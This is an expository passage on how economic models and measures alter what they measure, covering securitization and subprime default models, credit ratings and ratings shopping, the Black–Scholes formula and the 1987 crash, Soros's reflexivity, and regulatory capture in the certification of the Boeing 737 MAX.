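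They compared two ways of adding the same total amount of unexpected money. In the first, the central bank exceeded its rule by two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. The public's confidence that the low-growth rule was still in force fell to 4%, and by the end of the four years the change in expectations had cancelled essentially all of the direct gain in output. In the second, the bank exceeded its rule by eight standard deviations a month for only four months. The public quickly decided that the rule had changed, then reversed that judgment when the burst ended. After four years the effect of expectations on output was very small. The model was therefore more vulnerable to a small, persistent change than to a large, brief one.

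The gap between the rules also matters. When Leeper and Zha used rules closer to US experience, with money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, neither action had much effect through expectations after four years. They concluded that many of the decisions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, likewise describe this approach as sensible for modest actions over short periods. A policymaker can easily exceed those limits, as their own application shows. The interest rate path their method recommends for the United States from 2006 would have required large surprises in consecutive periods, and they acknowledge that the public might stop being surprised. Newer methods avoid the problem for a large class of models, but researchers must measure how the economy responds to several distinct kinds of policy shock.

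Economists still disagree about how often the Lucas critique matters in practice. Vansteenberghe (2026) sets out the conflicting evidence in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*. Lindé concluded in 2001 that the usual test could not detect the problem in small samples. Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique mattered only modestly for models of monetary policy, and he thought it unlikely that his tests were too weak to detect a larger effect. McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2020 that a central bank that stabilizes inflation well makes the Phillips curve look flatter in the data. On that view, the estimated curve changed because policy changed, as Lucas would have predicted.

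The share of new subprime loans that lenders sold to investors rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. This change was gradual and persistent, like the one that did the most damage in Leeper and Zha's simulations.

### What lenders stopped finding out

Subprime borrowers are, broadly, people who have recently had trouble repaying a debt. A lender *securitizes* their mortgages by selling them into a pool, and investors buy the right to the pool's payments. The investors see *hard information*, which anyone can verify, such as a borrower's credit score (usually a FICO score) and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. They do not see *soft information*, such as a loan officer's impression that the borrower may soon lose her job or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

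An example with invented numbers shows how selling loans weakens a lender's incentive to screen borrowers. A hundred people with the same credit score each apply for a $200,000 loan. Ten of them will default, costing the owner of each loan $50,000. The lender can identify those ten by interviewing every applicant, at $1,000 each. A lender that keeps all its loans spends $100,000 on interviews and saves $500,000. One that sells a random 90% of its loans spends the same amount but saves only $50,000 on average, so the interviews are no longer worth the cost. The lender breaks even on the interviews if it sells 80% of its loans, though counting the profit from selling the bad loans would lower that figure. Investors would pay more for loans to carefully screened borrowers, but they can't verify that the screening took place.

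Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, develop this argument formally and test it on subprime loans that lenders issued and securitized between 1997 and 2006. Their data cover over 90% of securitized subprime loans, and their reported results are for first-time home purchases. In their theory, investors know that lenders have stopped screening and pay less for the loans. A statistical model based on the earlier period still fails, because borrowers with the same credit score are now riskier as a group.

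If lenders were relying less on soft information, hard information should have explained more of the interest rates they charged. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same credit score also became more alike, and did so faster at low scores, where a loan officer's judgment should matter most. Below a score of 600, the spread of rates shrank by about 6.8% of its average size each year, compared with 2.5% at higher scores.

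Rajan and colleagues then built a default model on loans from 1997 to 2000, as an analyst at the time might have done. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. It underpredicted defaults for every later year, by a growing margin. For loans from 2004, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments.

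For the last two years, they also re-estimated the model on all loans up to the previous year, and then added the change in house prices over the two years after the loan. The table gives the average underprediction in percentage points.

| Loans issued in | Model from 1997–2000 | Re-estimated on all earlier loans | Re-estimated, with house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

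Newer data removed a little under half of the error. House prices accounted for much of the rest, especially for 2006, but the version of the model that included them used information about future prices that no forecaster could have had. The re-estimated model without house prices also had an unrealistic advantage because it used loans issued through 2005. At the start of 2006, an analyst would have had complete two-year default results only for loans issued through 2003. A forecaster who retrained every year would therefore have adapted more slowly than the table suggests.

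Two comparisons support the explanation based on soft information. From 2003, the model's errors were smaller for borrowers with full documentation than for those with little or no documentation. Fully documented borrowers had provided proof of income and assets, which left less for a loan officer to find out. The two groups lived largely in the same areas and so faced similar local economies. Rajan and colleagues also built models on the earliest low-documentation loans and used them to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. The average error was close to zero.

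They also found evidence against two other explanations. One was that lenders knowingly accepted riskier borrowers because selling loans gave them cheaper funds. That should have widened the range of interest rates they charged, but the range narrowed. The other was that borrowers inflated their credit scores. Inflated scores should drop soon after the borrower gets the loan, but such drops were more common among people with high scores, and the model's errors were largest at low scores.

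The main weakness is that Rajan and colleagues had only the securitization trend for the whole market, not how much each lender securitized. Anything else that steadily worsened the pool of poorly documented borrowers could produce a similar pattern. Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015), in a later version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, add that interest rates became worse predictors of default as securitization increased, which fits the idea that lenders had stopped using what they knew.

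*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) poses a more serious challenge. Using a database that covers between 37% and 70% of the US mortgage market, Kiefer and Mayock trained default models on loans from some years between 2004 and 2016 and tested them on loans from others. Both logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and random forests, a machine learning method, could be very inaccurate, including on loans issued after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to a changing economy. A credit score and a down payment describe the borrower on the day of the loan, but default depends on what happens afterwards to her income and the price of her house, and the link between those initial measures and default varies from one period to the next.

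A default model can fail because the economy is unstable, so its failure does not prove that lenders had changed their behavior. But instability alone does not explain why interest rates for similar borrowers converged, or why the errors were worse where soft information mattered more. Both processes were probably at work before 2008, and they call for different remedies. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for random forests. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse if it mixes in data from years when lenders screened borrowers differently.

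### The dispute over a score of 620

Comparing borrowers with nearly identical credit scores could avoid the problem of market-wide trends. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* reports that in the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two largest buyers of US mortgages, published research showing that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of defaults. The industry began to treat 620 as a dividing line. A borrower with a score of 621 is hardly safer than one with 619, so if the first borrower's loan is much easier to sell, a difference in how the two loans perform may show how selling loans affects lenders' screening of borrowers.

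In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) compared subprime loans that were more likely to be securitized with similar loans that were less likely to be. As Rajan and colleagues summarize the result, the loans more likely to be securitized defaulted more often. The effect appeared only where a lender's effort and soft information could make a difference. Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization had weakened subprime lenders' incentive to screen.

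The economists Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman gave a different explanation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had put the cutoff in their guidelines to show lenders which applications needed closer examination. A lender following that advice would look harder at a borrower with a score of 619 than at one with 621, whether or not it planned to sell either loan. Borrowers just below the cutoff would then default less. In Bubb and Kaufman's main sample of loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share of loans sold did not. If loans were no easier to sell above 620, ease of sale could not explain the jump in defaults.

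Keys and colleagues replied that this sample mixed loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private buyers, and that the rule of thumb applied only to loans with little documentation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig later compared prime and subprime loans, including some that banks had kept. They again found that securitization affected screening in low-documentation subprime lending, where both the share of loans sold and how quickly they were sold seemed to matter.

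Bubb and Kaufman's objection is strong against using the cutoff as evidence about the whole mortgage market, but weaker against a claim limited to poorly documented subprime loans, where Rajan and colleagues found the largest errors. Either way, the cutoff changed what the credit score meant. Lenders took less care just above 620, so borrowers there defaulted more often than those just below it, even though a higher score is supposed to indicate lower risk.

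### From risky loans to AAA securities

Investors usually relied on ratings from agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, whose highest grade is AAA, instead of studying the loans themselves. An issuer, typically an investment bank, could obtain that grade for most of a pool of risky mortgages by dividing the pool into slices, or *tranches*. The lowest slice takes the first losses, the middle slices take the next ones, and the top slice loses money only after the others have lost everything.

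Suppose a pool contains 1,000 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a default costs half the loan. The top slice makes up 80% of the pool, so it loses money only if the pool's losses exceed 20%, which would take more than 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults will nearly always be between 80 and 120, so the top slice is about as safe as an investment can be.

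Now suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of a nationwide fall in house prices in which 45% of borrowers default, and that otherwise about 8% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but the top slice loses money one time in twenty. Records from years without such a fall would look just like those of a slightly safer pool with independent defaults. The rating therefore depends on an assumption about how likely borrowers are to default together, which analysts cannot test with data from those years.

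Issuers then bought lower-grade slices from many pools, combined them into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), and divided these into new slices. Large parts of the CDOs also received AAA ratings. In the example, a middle slice that covers losses between 10% and 20% of its pool is safe in a normal year. If house prices fall nationwide, losses reach 22.5% and that slice is worth nothing. The same happens to the middle slices of every similar pool at the same time, so combining them provides no protection, and even the top slice of the CDO becomes worthless. Issuers sold $386 billion of CDOs in 2006. About a quarter of the underlying assets were home equity loans, mostly subprime.

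The agencies' models estimated risk from hard information, such as credit scores and the location of the house, and issuers worked out how to get the most AAA securities from a given set of mortgages under these models. Seru and colleagues describe the same incentive among lenders, who gained by making loans that looked good on the facts reported to investors, even when unreported facts pointed to a worse borrower. A rating model that had worked on loans chosen for other reasons now had to assess loans that people had chosen partly because the model would rate them well.

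### Shopping for a rating

The issuer of a security also pays for its rating, and can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion before deciding which to hire. This *ratings shopping* can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because investors see only the opinions that the issuer chose. Suppose the top slice of a pool needs a cushion of 20%, meaning that the slices below it should make up a fifth of the pool. Each agency makes an independent estimate that is right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the issuer picks the lower of two estimates, the cushion will average 17.7%. If it picks the lowest of three, the average falls to 16.6%.

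At this stage the issuer has only chosen among the agencies, without changing how any of them rates securities. Standards can fall once agencies react to the business they lose. An agency that repeatedly requires a larger cushion than its competitors will win few contracts, and its managers may start to wonder whether its model is too strict. Their doubt can be sincere, since competitors with apparently good records are rating the same securities more generously. But each time an agency loosens its model in response, its ratings move closer to what issuers want, and later comparisons between agencies will make the looser standard look normal.

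Rajan and colleagues test indirectly whether the agencies saw the problem. If the agencies had seen it, AAA securities should have had larger cushions in the pools where the old default model was most wrong. Among pools from 2005 and 2006, the size of the cushion was at best weakly related to the model's error. Rajan and colleagues conclude that the agencies either did not know that loan quality had changed or chose to overlook it. They also cite two early studies of CDOs, in which Benmelech and Dlugosz, and Griffin and Tang, argued that ratings had been generous relative to realistic expectations about the future.

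### Rising prices as confirmation

A pension fund that would never lend to a subprime borrower could buy a AAA security made from subprime loans. Good ratings brought more money into mortgages, which let more people bid for houses and probably helped raise prices. Rising prices then kept defaults down, because a borrower who cannot make her payments can often sell the house at a profit or borrow more against it. The low default rate made the ratings look right. The investor George Soros calls this kind of loop reflexivity.

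The first and last steps of this loop are better supported than the middle one. The number of securitized subprime loans in Rajan and colleagues' sample more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2006, when investor demand was strong, and lower house prices clearly contributed to the defaults that followed. But Rajan and colleagues did not measure how much securitization had contributed to the earlier rise in prices, and they acknowledge that the two may have reinforced each other. This makes the last column of their results, which controls for house prices, harder to interpret. If securitization helped to inflate prices and so made the later fall worse, the results in that column leave out some of the damage it did.

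Rising prices hid only part of the problem. The old default model was already underpredicting defaults on loans issued in 2004 or earlier, even though national house prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were issued. One reason may be that over 70% of loans in the sample carried a penalty for early repayment, which made it more expensive for a struggling borrower to sell. An analyst who compared predicted and actual defaults by year of issue could have seen a warning while prices were still rising, but only after waiting two years for each group of loans.

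### Honest mistakes or lower standards?

Perhaps the agencies made the same mistake as everyone else. Research that Rajan and colleagues cite suggests that market participants could have known how strongly foreclosures depended on house prices, and that analysts considered a fall in prices unlikely. Home buyers made a similar error, although nobody was paying them to be optimistic. In a survey that Kiefer and Mayock describe, buyers' expectations broadly matched price movements from 2003 to 2006 but diverged sharply from them starting in 2007. The poor performance of default models after 2008 also shows that mortgage defaults are hard to forecast even without a securitization boom.

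The expectation that house prices would keep rising explains a good deal, but it does not excuse the agencies' business practices. It affected loans of every kind, while the default model's errors were concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores and little documentation. The agencies had reason to look for a problem there, because they could see in the loan records that lenders were requiring less proof of income. The share of loans with limited or no documentation rose from about 25% in 1997 to about 45% in 2006.

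Honest error and pressure from issuers can also work together. An issuer profits from shopping only if agencies make different mistakes. In the example above, it gains nothing if every agency estimates a cushion of exactly 20%, and it gains more as their estimates become less reliable. Uncertainty about house prices and about the new borrowers would therefore have made shopping more effective, even if no analyst decided to mislead investors. The weak relation between cushions and prediction errors fits this account and simple ignorance equally well, so it is little help in judging how much of the inflation in ratings was due to the agencies' incentives.

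### After the losses

The correction came from defaults rather than from a review of the models. In the eight months from July 2007, an index based on AAA slices of subprime pools fell by about 45%. That November, S&P changed its default model to rely less on credit scores and raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%. S&P could do this because it still had a standard for judging its ratings. They were supposed to measure how likely investors were to lose money, and the losses showed that they had not.

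The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 also tried to change incentives. It told federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules, and it generally requires firms that securitize loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with an exemption for mortgages that meet certain standards. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, a lender that keeps 5% of every loan saves only $25,000 by spending $100,000 on interviews, so it still has no reason to hold them. If it instead keeps the slice that absorbs losses first, worth 5% of the pool, or $1 million, it bears the entire $500,000 of losses and will want to interview everyone. The rules allow either form. Issuers also still pay for ratings, so they still have an incentive to shop for a favorable one.

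Private securitization of mortgages collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered by 2020, according to Kiefer and Mayock. Lenders were meanwhile automating more decisions, which makes them more dependent on hard information even when they keep the loans. In 2019 US regulators raised the threshold below which a home loan needs no full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. The change would exempt an estimated 72% of the mortgage transactions covered by the new rule, up from 56%, according to an analysis cited in the rule. In many of those cases lenders can use a computer's estimate of the home's value, and inflated values are one of the problems that careful loan officers used to catch.

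## Option pricing: a theory that changed the market that tested it

Mortgage lenders adapted to statistical models in ways that made the models less accurate. Nearly the opposite happened on the Chicago Board Options Exchange in the 1970s, where a formula for pricing options fitted prices badly at first and then, as traders began to use it, very well. The good fit ended with the stock market crash of 1987, which one application of the formula may have made worse. Economists test a pricing theory by comparing it with market prices. If traders use the theory to set those prices, a close match may result as much from that use as from the theory being true.

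### What an option is worth

A *call option* gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the *strike price*, on or before a given date. A *put option* gives the right to sell at a fixed price. Calls appeal to speculators because they cost much less than the shares, and a buyer can lose only the price of the option. That price would seem to depend on how likely the share is to rise.

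In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes showed that, under certain assumptions, an option's value does not depend on the share's expected return. Robert C. Merton, a son of the sociologist who described the self-fulfilling bank run, reached the same result by a different route. Suppose that a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month, that interest rates are zero, and that a call option lets its holder buy the share for $100. The option will end up worth either $20 or nothing. A trader can get the same payoff without the option by borrowing $60, adding $6.67 of her own money and buying two-thirds of a share. If the share rises, her holding is worth $80, and she has $20 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her holding is worth $60, and she has nothing left.

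The option should therefore also cost $6.67. If it sold for $9, traders could sell it, spend $6.67 on the copy and keep $2.33 whatever the share did. The London Review of Books' *Fear in the Markets* explains that this kind of trading, known as arbitrage, lowers the higher price and raises the lower one until the gap closes. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the share will rise, so an optimist and a pessimist should agree on the option's price. The price does depend on how far the share can move. If the share's two possible values were $140 and $80, the option would cost $13.33.

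Real share prices change continually, so a trader has to keep adjusting the copy, or *replicating portfolio*. The Black–Scholes–Merton formula gives the cost of doing this from five numbers: the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate on riskless loans and the share's *volatility*, which measures how much its price fluctuates. It assumes that traders pay no commissions, can borrow as much as they like at that interest rate, and can sell borrowed shares without penalty. It also assumes that percentage changes in the share price roughly follow a bell curve, which makes very large moves extremely rare.

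Volatility is the only one of the five numbers that traders can't look up. But they can run the formula backwards to find the volatility at which it gives an option's market price. This is called the option's *implied volatility*. For a three-month call on a $100 share, with a strike price of $100 and no interest, the formula gives about $4 if volatility is 20% a year and about $8 if it is 40%. A market price of $6 therefore implies a volatility of about 30%. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on it that expire on the same date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices.

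### Three phases in Chicago

The Chicago exchange opened on April 26, 1973. Until then options had traded informally through brokers, and many people considered them a form of gambling. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the first day. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, he found call options trading 30–40% above those prices and telephoned Scholes in a panic to say, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked the figures and stood by them. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell the overpriced options.

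In *An Equation and its Worlds*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) traces how well the Black-Scholes formula fit option prices over time. Black and Scholes had tested it on the diaries of a New York options broker and found only a rough match. Scholes's student Dan Galai then found that early prices on the Chicago exchange deviated from it even more. By the second half of the 1970s the deviations had become too small to matter economically, and the economist Mark Rubinstein's tests on the exchange's records broadly confirmed the formula. The fit deteriorated again after the crash of 1987.

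| Period | Prices compared with the formula | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1973, New York | Rough fit, with prices generally favoring sellers | Black and Scholes, from one broker's diaries |
| April 26, 1973, Chicago | Calls 30–40% too expensive | Gladstein's recollection |
| Early years in Chicago | Larger deviations than in New York | Galai |
| 1976–1978, Chicago | Deviations economically insignificant | Rubinstein, from transaction records |
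| Since October 1987 | Implied volatility differs persistently between strike prices | Rubinstein and later studies |

The first-day figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from one trader's memory. Even with good records, the market price can be uncertain. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) repeats Rubinstein's example of ten identical options on the camera maker Polaroid that traded while its shares stayed at $37.50. One sold for $3.25, eight for $3.375 and one for $3.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out trades from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when he thought special circumstances distorted prices. This was reasonable, but it excluded what were often the busiest minutes of trading.

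Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices calculated from the formula. His instructions explained how to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other, which was called *spreading*. If one option implied a volatility of 25% and another 35%, this trading would raise the first option's price and lower the second's, bringing their implied volatilities closer together. Rubinstein tested the formula by checking whether implied volatilities were equal, so traders who followed Black's instructions were helping it pass.

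### Degrees of performativity

The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance performative if it does something instead of reporting something, as when a person says "I apologize." The French sociologist Michel Callon extended the idea to economics. MacKenzie distinguishes four ways in which a piece of economics, such as a formula, can be performative:

- *Generic performativity*: people in the economy, such as traders or regulators, use it.
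- *Effective performativity*: their use of it makes a difference to what happens.
- *Barnesian performativity*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the economy more like the theory.
- *Counterperformativity*: their use of it makes the economy less like the theory.

Generic performativity is easy to establish for the options formula. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago trading firm, managers started the day by discussing whether the firm should buy or sell volatility. But using a theory does not necessarily change anything. The other three categories are harder to establish because they require evidence about cause and effect.

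Some philosophers object to the word "performativity." Maki notes that sociologists say one thing "performs" another whenever the first contributes to the second's existence or changes its properties. This is much looser than Austin's meaning, in which saying "I apologize" is the apology. Publishing a formula does not set a price in that way. MacKenzie and Bamford accept the point and describe their claims as causal. Their concession also weakens the contrast some sociologists draw between performing an economy and describing it, since a formula that influences prices can also describe them accurately.

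MacKenzie does not claim that traders could have made just any formula true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake that doubled every price, traders using the result would have lost money systematically, and others would have profited by building the cheaper copy. The cost of that copy limited how far traders' use of the formula could move prices. When trading was expensive, prices could differ widely from this cost before arbitrage became profitable, so custom and belief had more room to influence them.

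### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Investors who own shares can limit their losses by buying puts, but this is expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realized that investors could instead make an approximate copy of a put by trading according to the formula. He later helped found a firm that offered this service, called *portfolio insurance*, to large investors.

Suppose that a fund's shares trade at $100 and that it wants protection for three months against a fall below $90. With volatility of 20% and no interest, the formula tells the fund to sell 13% of its holding at the start. It must then sell more as the price falls and buy shares back if the price recovers. If the price falls soon after the start, the required sales are:

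| Share price | Total share of holding sold |
|---|---|
| $100 | 13% |
| $95 | 28% |
| $90 | 48% |
| $85 | 70% |
| $80 | 87% |

In practice, insurers mostly sold futures on the Standard & Poor's 500 index instead of selling the shares themselves. The seller of such a contract gains when the index falls. The insurers often adjusted their positions every day.

The formula assumes that an investor's trades do not affect prices, which is nearly true for one small fund. But when many large funds follow the same schedule, their selling can push prices down, which then forces them to sell more. Traders call this a *gamma trap*, after the Greek letter for how fast the required position changes as the price moves. In the example, the fund has to sell about another 20% of its holding each time the price falls $5 near the $90 level it wanted to protect.

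On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. The Standard & Poor's index fell about 20%, and futures on it fell 29%. The economists Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that, if share prices moved as the formula assumes, the futures had a 10⁻¹⁶⁰ probability of falling that far. According to Leland, the futures trader at his firm told his bosses that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero.

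Insurers clearly had reason to sell heavily that day, and the larger fall in the futures they used is consistent with this. But other frightened investors could have sold futures too. Many people had expected share prices to fall, though not so quickly, and prices also fell steeply that month in countries where portfolio insurance was rare. MacKenzie considers it impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash. In 2000, the moderator of a discussion in Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* still described such hedging techniques as among the most controversial topics in finance. The crash is therefore a plausible but unproven case of counterperformativity.

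Its effect on option prices is easier to see. Before the crash, a graph of implied volatility against strike price was roughly flat. Since then it has typically sloped or curved. For index options, implied volatility is highest at low strike prices, where a put pays out only after a large fall. Traders call this pattern the *volatility skew* or *smile*. According to research MacKenzie cites, the skew is too large to be only a correction for how often extreme moves occur. He suggests it may partly be a collective defense by traders, whose market had nearly collapsed.

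Portfolio insurance is one of three routes to counterperformativity that MacKenzie and Bamford describe. The second is gaming, as when issuers designed mortgage securities around the rating agencies' models. The third is deliberate counterperformativity, and their example is the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyer and the seller of every option traded on a US exchange. If enough traders could not pay what they owed, the corporation could fail and bring down the whole market, so it requires deposits to cover possible losses. In fieldwork in 1999 and 2000, MacKenzie was surprised to find it using probability distributions that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had promoted in the 1960s, under which extreme price moves are far more common than under a bell curve. The corporation had adopted this pessimistic model to make such a dangerous market less likely.

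### Did use of the formula cause the fit?

MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage. A sceptic could accept the first reason and reject the second. Commissions fell, and professional traders now competed on an organized exchange, so prices might have approached the same level even if nobody had used the formula.

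The general fall in option prices cannot settle this, because Black and Scholes published their formula at almost the same time as the exchange opened. MacKenzie and Bamford say nobody can be certain how much of the fall to attribute to each. Galai found that prices on the new exchange at first fitted the formula less well than those in the informal New York market. This counts a little against the sceptic, though competition on the exchange may have needed a few years to improve the fit.

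Some evidence also supports the sceptic. The mathematician Edward Thorp and his colleague Sheen Kassouf were already trading similar combinations of shares and options, in the same ratio, before Black and Scholes published. They regularly earned far more than the riskless interest rate, so mispriced options were already attracting skilled traders. More such traders, and cheaper trading, might have brought prices down anyway.

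The pattern across strike prices is better evidence that use of the formula mattered. Traders compared options by implied volatility because the formula made that comparison possible, and Black instructed them on which differences to trade. Lower commissions would have made such trading more profitable, but they do not by themselves explain why traders were looking for those differences. The evidence would be stronger still if implied volatilities had converged sooner among options whose traders subscribed to Black's sheets than among similar options whose traders did not.

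Option prices after 1987 rule out one rival explanation, that the formula was simply correct and traders gradually learned this. Prices moved away from the formula even as market conditions continued to move closer to most of its assumptions, so cheap trading was not enough to maintain the fit. This does not prove that traders had created the earlier fit by using the formula. They may have shared its assumption that crashes were extremely unlikely and abandoned that belief when one happened.

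The two explanations are also hard to separate because the formula helped change market conditions. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, limited how much stock traders could buy on credit. Regulators let options dealers finance their hedges entirely with borrowed money if their positions stayed close to the ratio the formula recommended. This made the formula's unrealistic assumption of unlimited borrowing more realistic for dealers who followed it. A lawyer for the exchange also credited the formula with removing the association between options and gambling, which helped the exchange grow.

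The evidence best supports a limited version of the performative claim. Traders who used the formula probably helped make implied volatilities equal across strike prices, within limits set by the cost of replicating an option. How much they contributed to the overall fall in option prices is unknown.

### Soros's reflexivity

The investor George Soros developed a broader account of how beliefs change markets. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) begins with fallibility, the idea that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased or inconsistent. Their thinking has two functions. The *cognitive function* is to understand the world, and the *manipulative function* is to change it to their advantage. In the first, the world affects the mind, and in the second, the mind affects the world.

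When both operate at once, they interfere, because neither has a fixed starting point. A person who says "It is raining" can check by looking outside, but saying "I love you" may change how the other person behaves, and that response may change whether the statement is true. An investor's claim that a company is valuable can also affect its own truth, because a high share price can improve the company's finances.

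Soros mentions companies that issue shares at inflated prices to raise their earnings per share. In a hypothetical example, a company with 10 million shares earns $10 million a year, or $1 a share, and investors pay $40 a share because they expect growth. The company issues 2.5 million new shares at that price and spends the $100 million on a duller business that also earns $10 million a year. It now earns $1.60 a share. This 60% growth seems to confirm the investors' expectations, even though neither business has improved.

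Feedback is negative if it brings beliefs and reality closer together and positive if it drives them apart. Soros explains booms and busts as positive feedback between a real trend and a misconception about it. At first, few investors notice the trend. Once they do, their buying strengthens it. If the trend survives a setback, they become more confident and their expectations move further from reality. Eventually they recognize the mistake, but many keep investing anyway for a time. Then the trend reverses, and prices usually fall faster than they rose because investors who have borrowed heavily are forced to sell.

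His example from international banking shows how this can corrupt a measure. In the 1970s, banks judged the creditworthiness of countries such as Brazil by ratios like debt to national income, which they considered objective. New lending improved the ratios, which attracted more lending. The boom ended in 1982, after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

Reflexivity and performativity overlap, but reflexivity requires people with mistaken beliefs, which their actions reinforce or correct. A formula need not be mistaken to be performative, and it can take effect through software, deposit rules and trading routines even when the people involved doubt it or have never heard of it. Soros also expects self-reinforcing beliefs to fail eventually because they don't fit reality, whereas a performative model can come to a lasting match with the world it helped create, as the stable models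 in credit scoring do.

Critics have told Soros that reflexivity is obvious. He agrees up to a point, but replies that it contradicts basic assumptions of economics, and that economists protected those assumptions by leaving reflexivity out. Some economists have been sympathetic. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credits him with an important analytical contribution, connecting the two functions through a pair of feedback loops. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) agrees that standard models assume away the kind of fallibility he describes, where people cannot attach probabilities to what they do not know, but argues that mathematical models can include it.

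Soros also argued that reflexivity separates the social sciences from the natural sciences, so the two need different methods. Eric Beinhocker replied that the two lie on a spectrum and that human and non-human complex systems have much in common. Soros largely conceded this in a postscript. He still wanted to keep the sciences separate in the near term, to weaken the hold of rational choice theory on economics, but accepted that the separation could do more harm than good in the long run.

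He has most trouble answering the objection that his theory is hard to test. He admits that it is pseudo-scientific by the standards of his teacher, the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation, though he says the same of the theory of efficient markets. Instead of a test, he offers his own trading, in which he compares his expectations with market prices and takes a loss if he decides he was wrong. One investor's profits are weak evidence for a general theory, because they may come from skills that have little to do with it. The boom–bust model also doesn't predict when the reversal will come, and it allows negative feedback to stop the process at any point, so it is consistent with both a boom that fades quietly and one that ends in a crash.

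## Aircraft certification: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A new airliner has an official judge, unlike the options formula, which was tested by market prices that nobody is in charge of. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a design before an airline can carry passengers in it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two had crashed, killing 346 people, after software that few pilots knew about repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, and Boeing had kept important facts from the agency. The company may simply have deceived a regulator whose standards were sound, or the regulator may have come to judge planes much as the company did.

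### What counts as capture

The idea that regulators end up serving the firms they regulate owes much to the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought firms want the state to subsidize them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices.

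One of his tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads lost business to trucks mainly on short trips, so they had the most to gain from strict limits in states where the average rail journey was short. Limits did tend to be stricter in those states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railroad.

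Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, but people now closely associate it with the idea. Later writers have added other ways for an industry to get what it wants. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, separates several of them:

- *Material interest*: an agency may depend on the industry for its budget, legislators whom the industry supports may put pressure on it, or its officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry.
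- *Dependence on information*: an agency acting in good faith may have to rely on what firms tell it, without the means to check. Firms can also bury it in complex submissions that it is legally obliged to consider.
- *Shared outlook*, or cultural capture: officials who spend their days with people from the industry may come to see problems as the industry does.

A ban on taking industry jobs might help with the first of these, and hiring more experts with the second. A shared outlook is harder to correct because the officials believe they are serving the public. It is also hard to measure. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a review of 39 studies, proposes 33 behavioral signs that researchers could look for.

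Critics often allege capture after a disaster, usually on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who claims to have found it should do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
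2. Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

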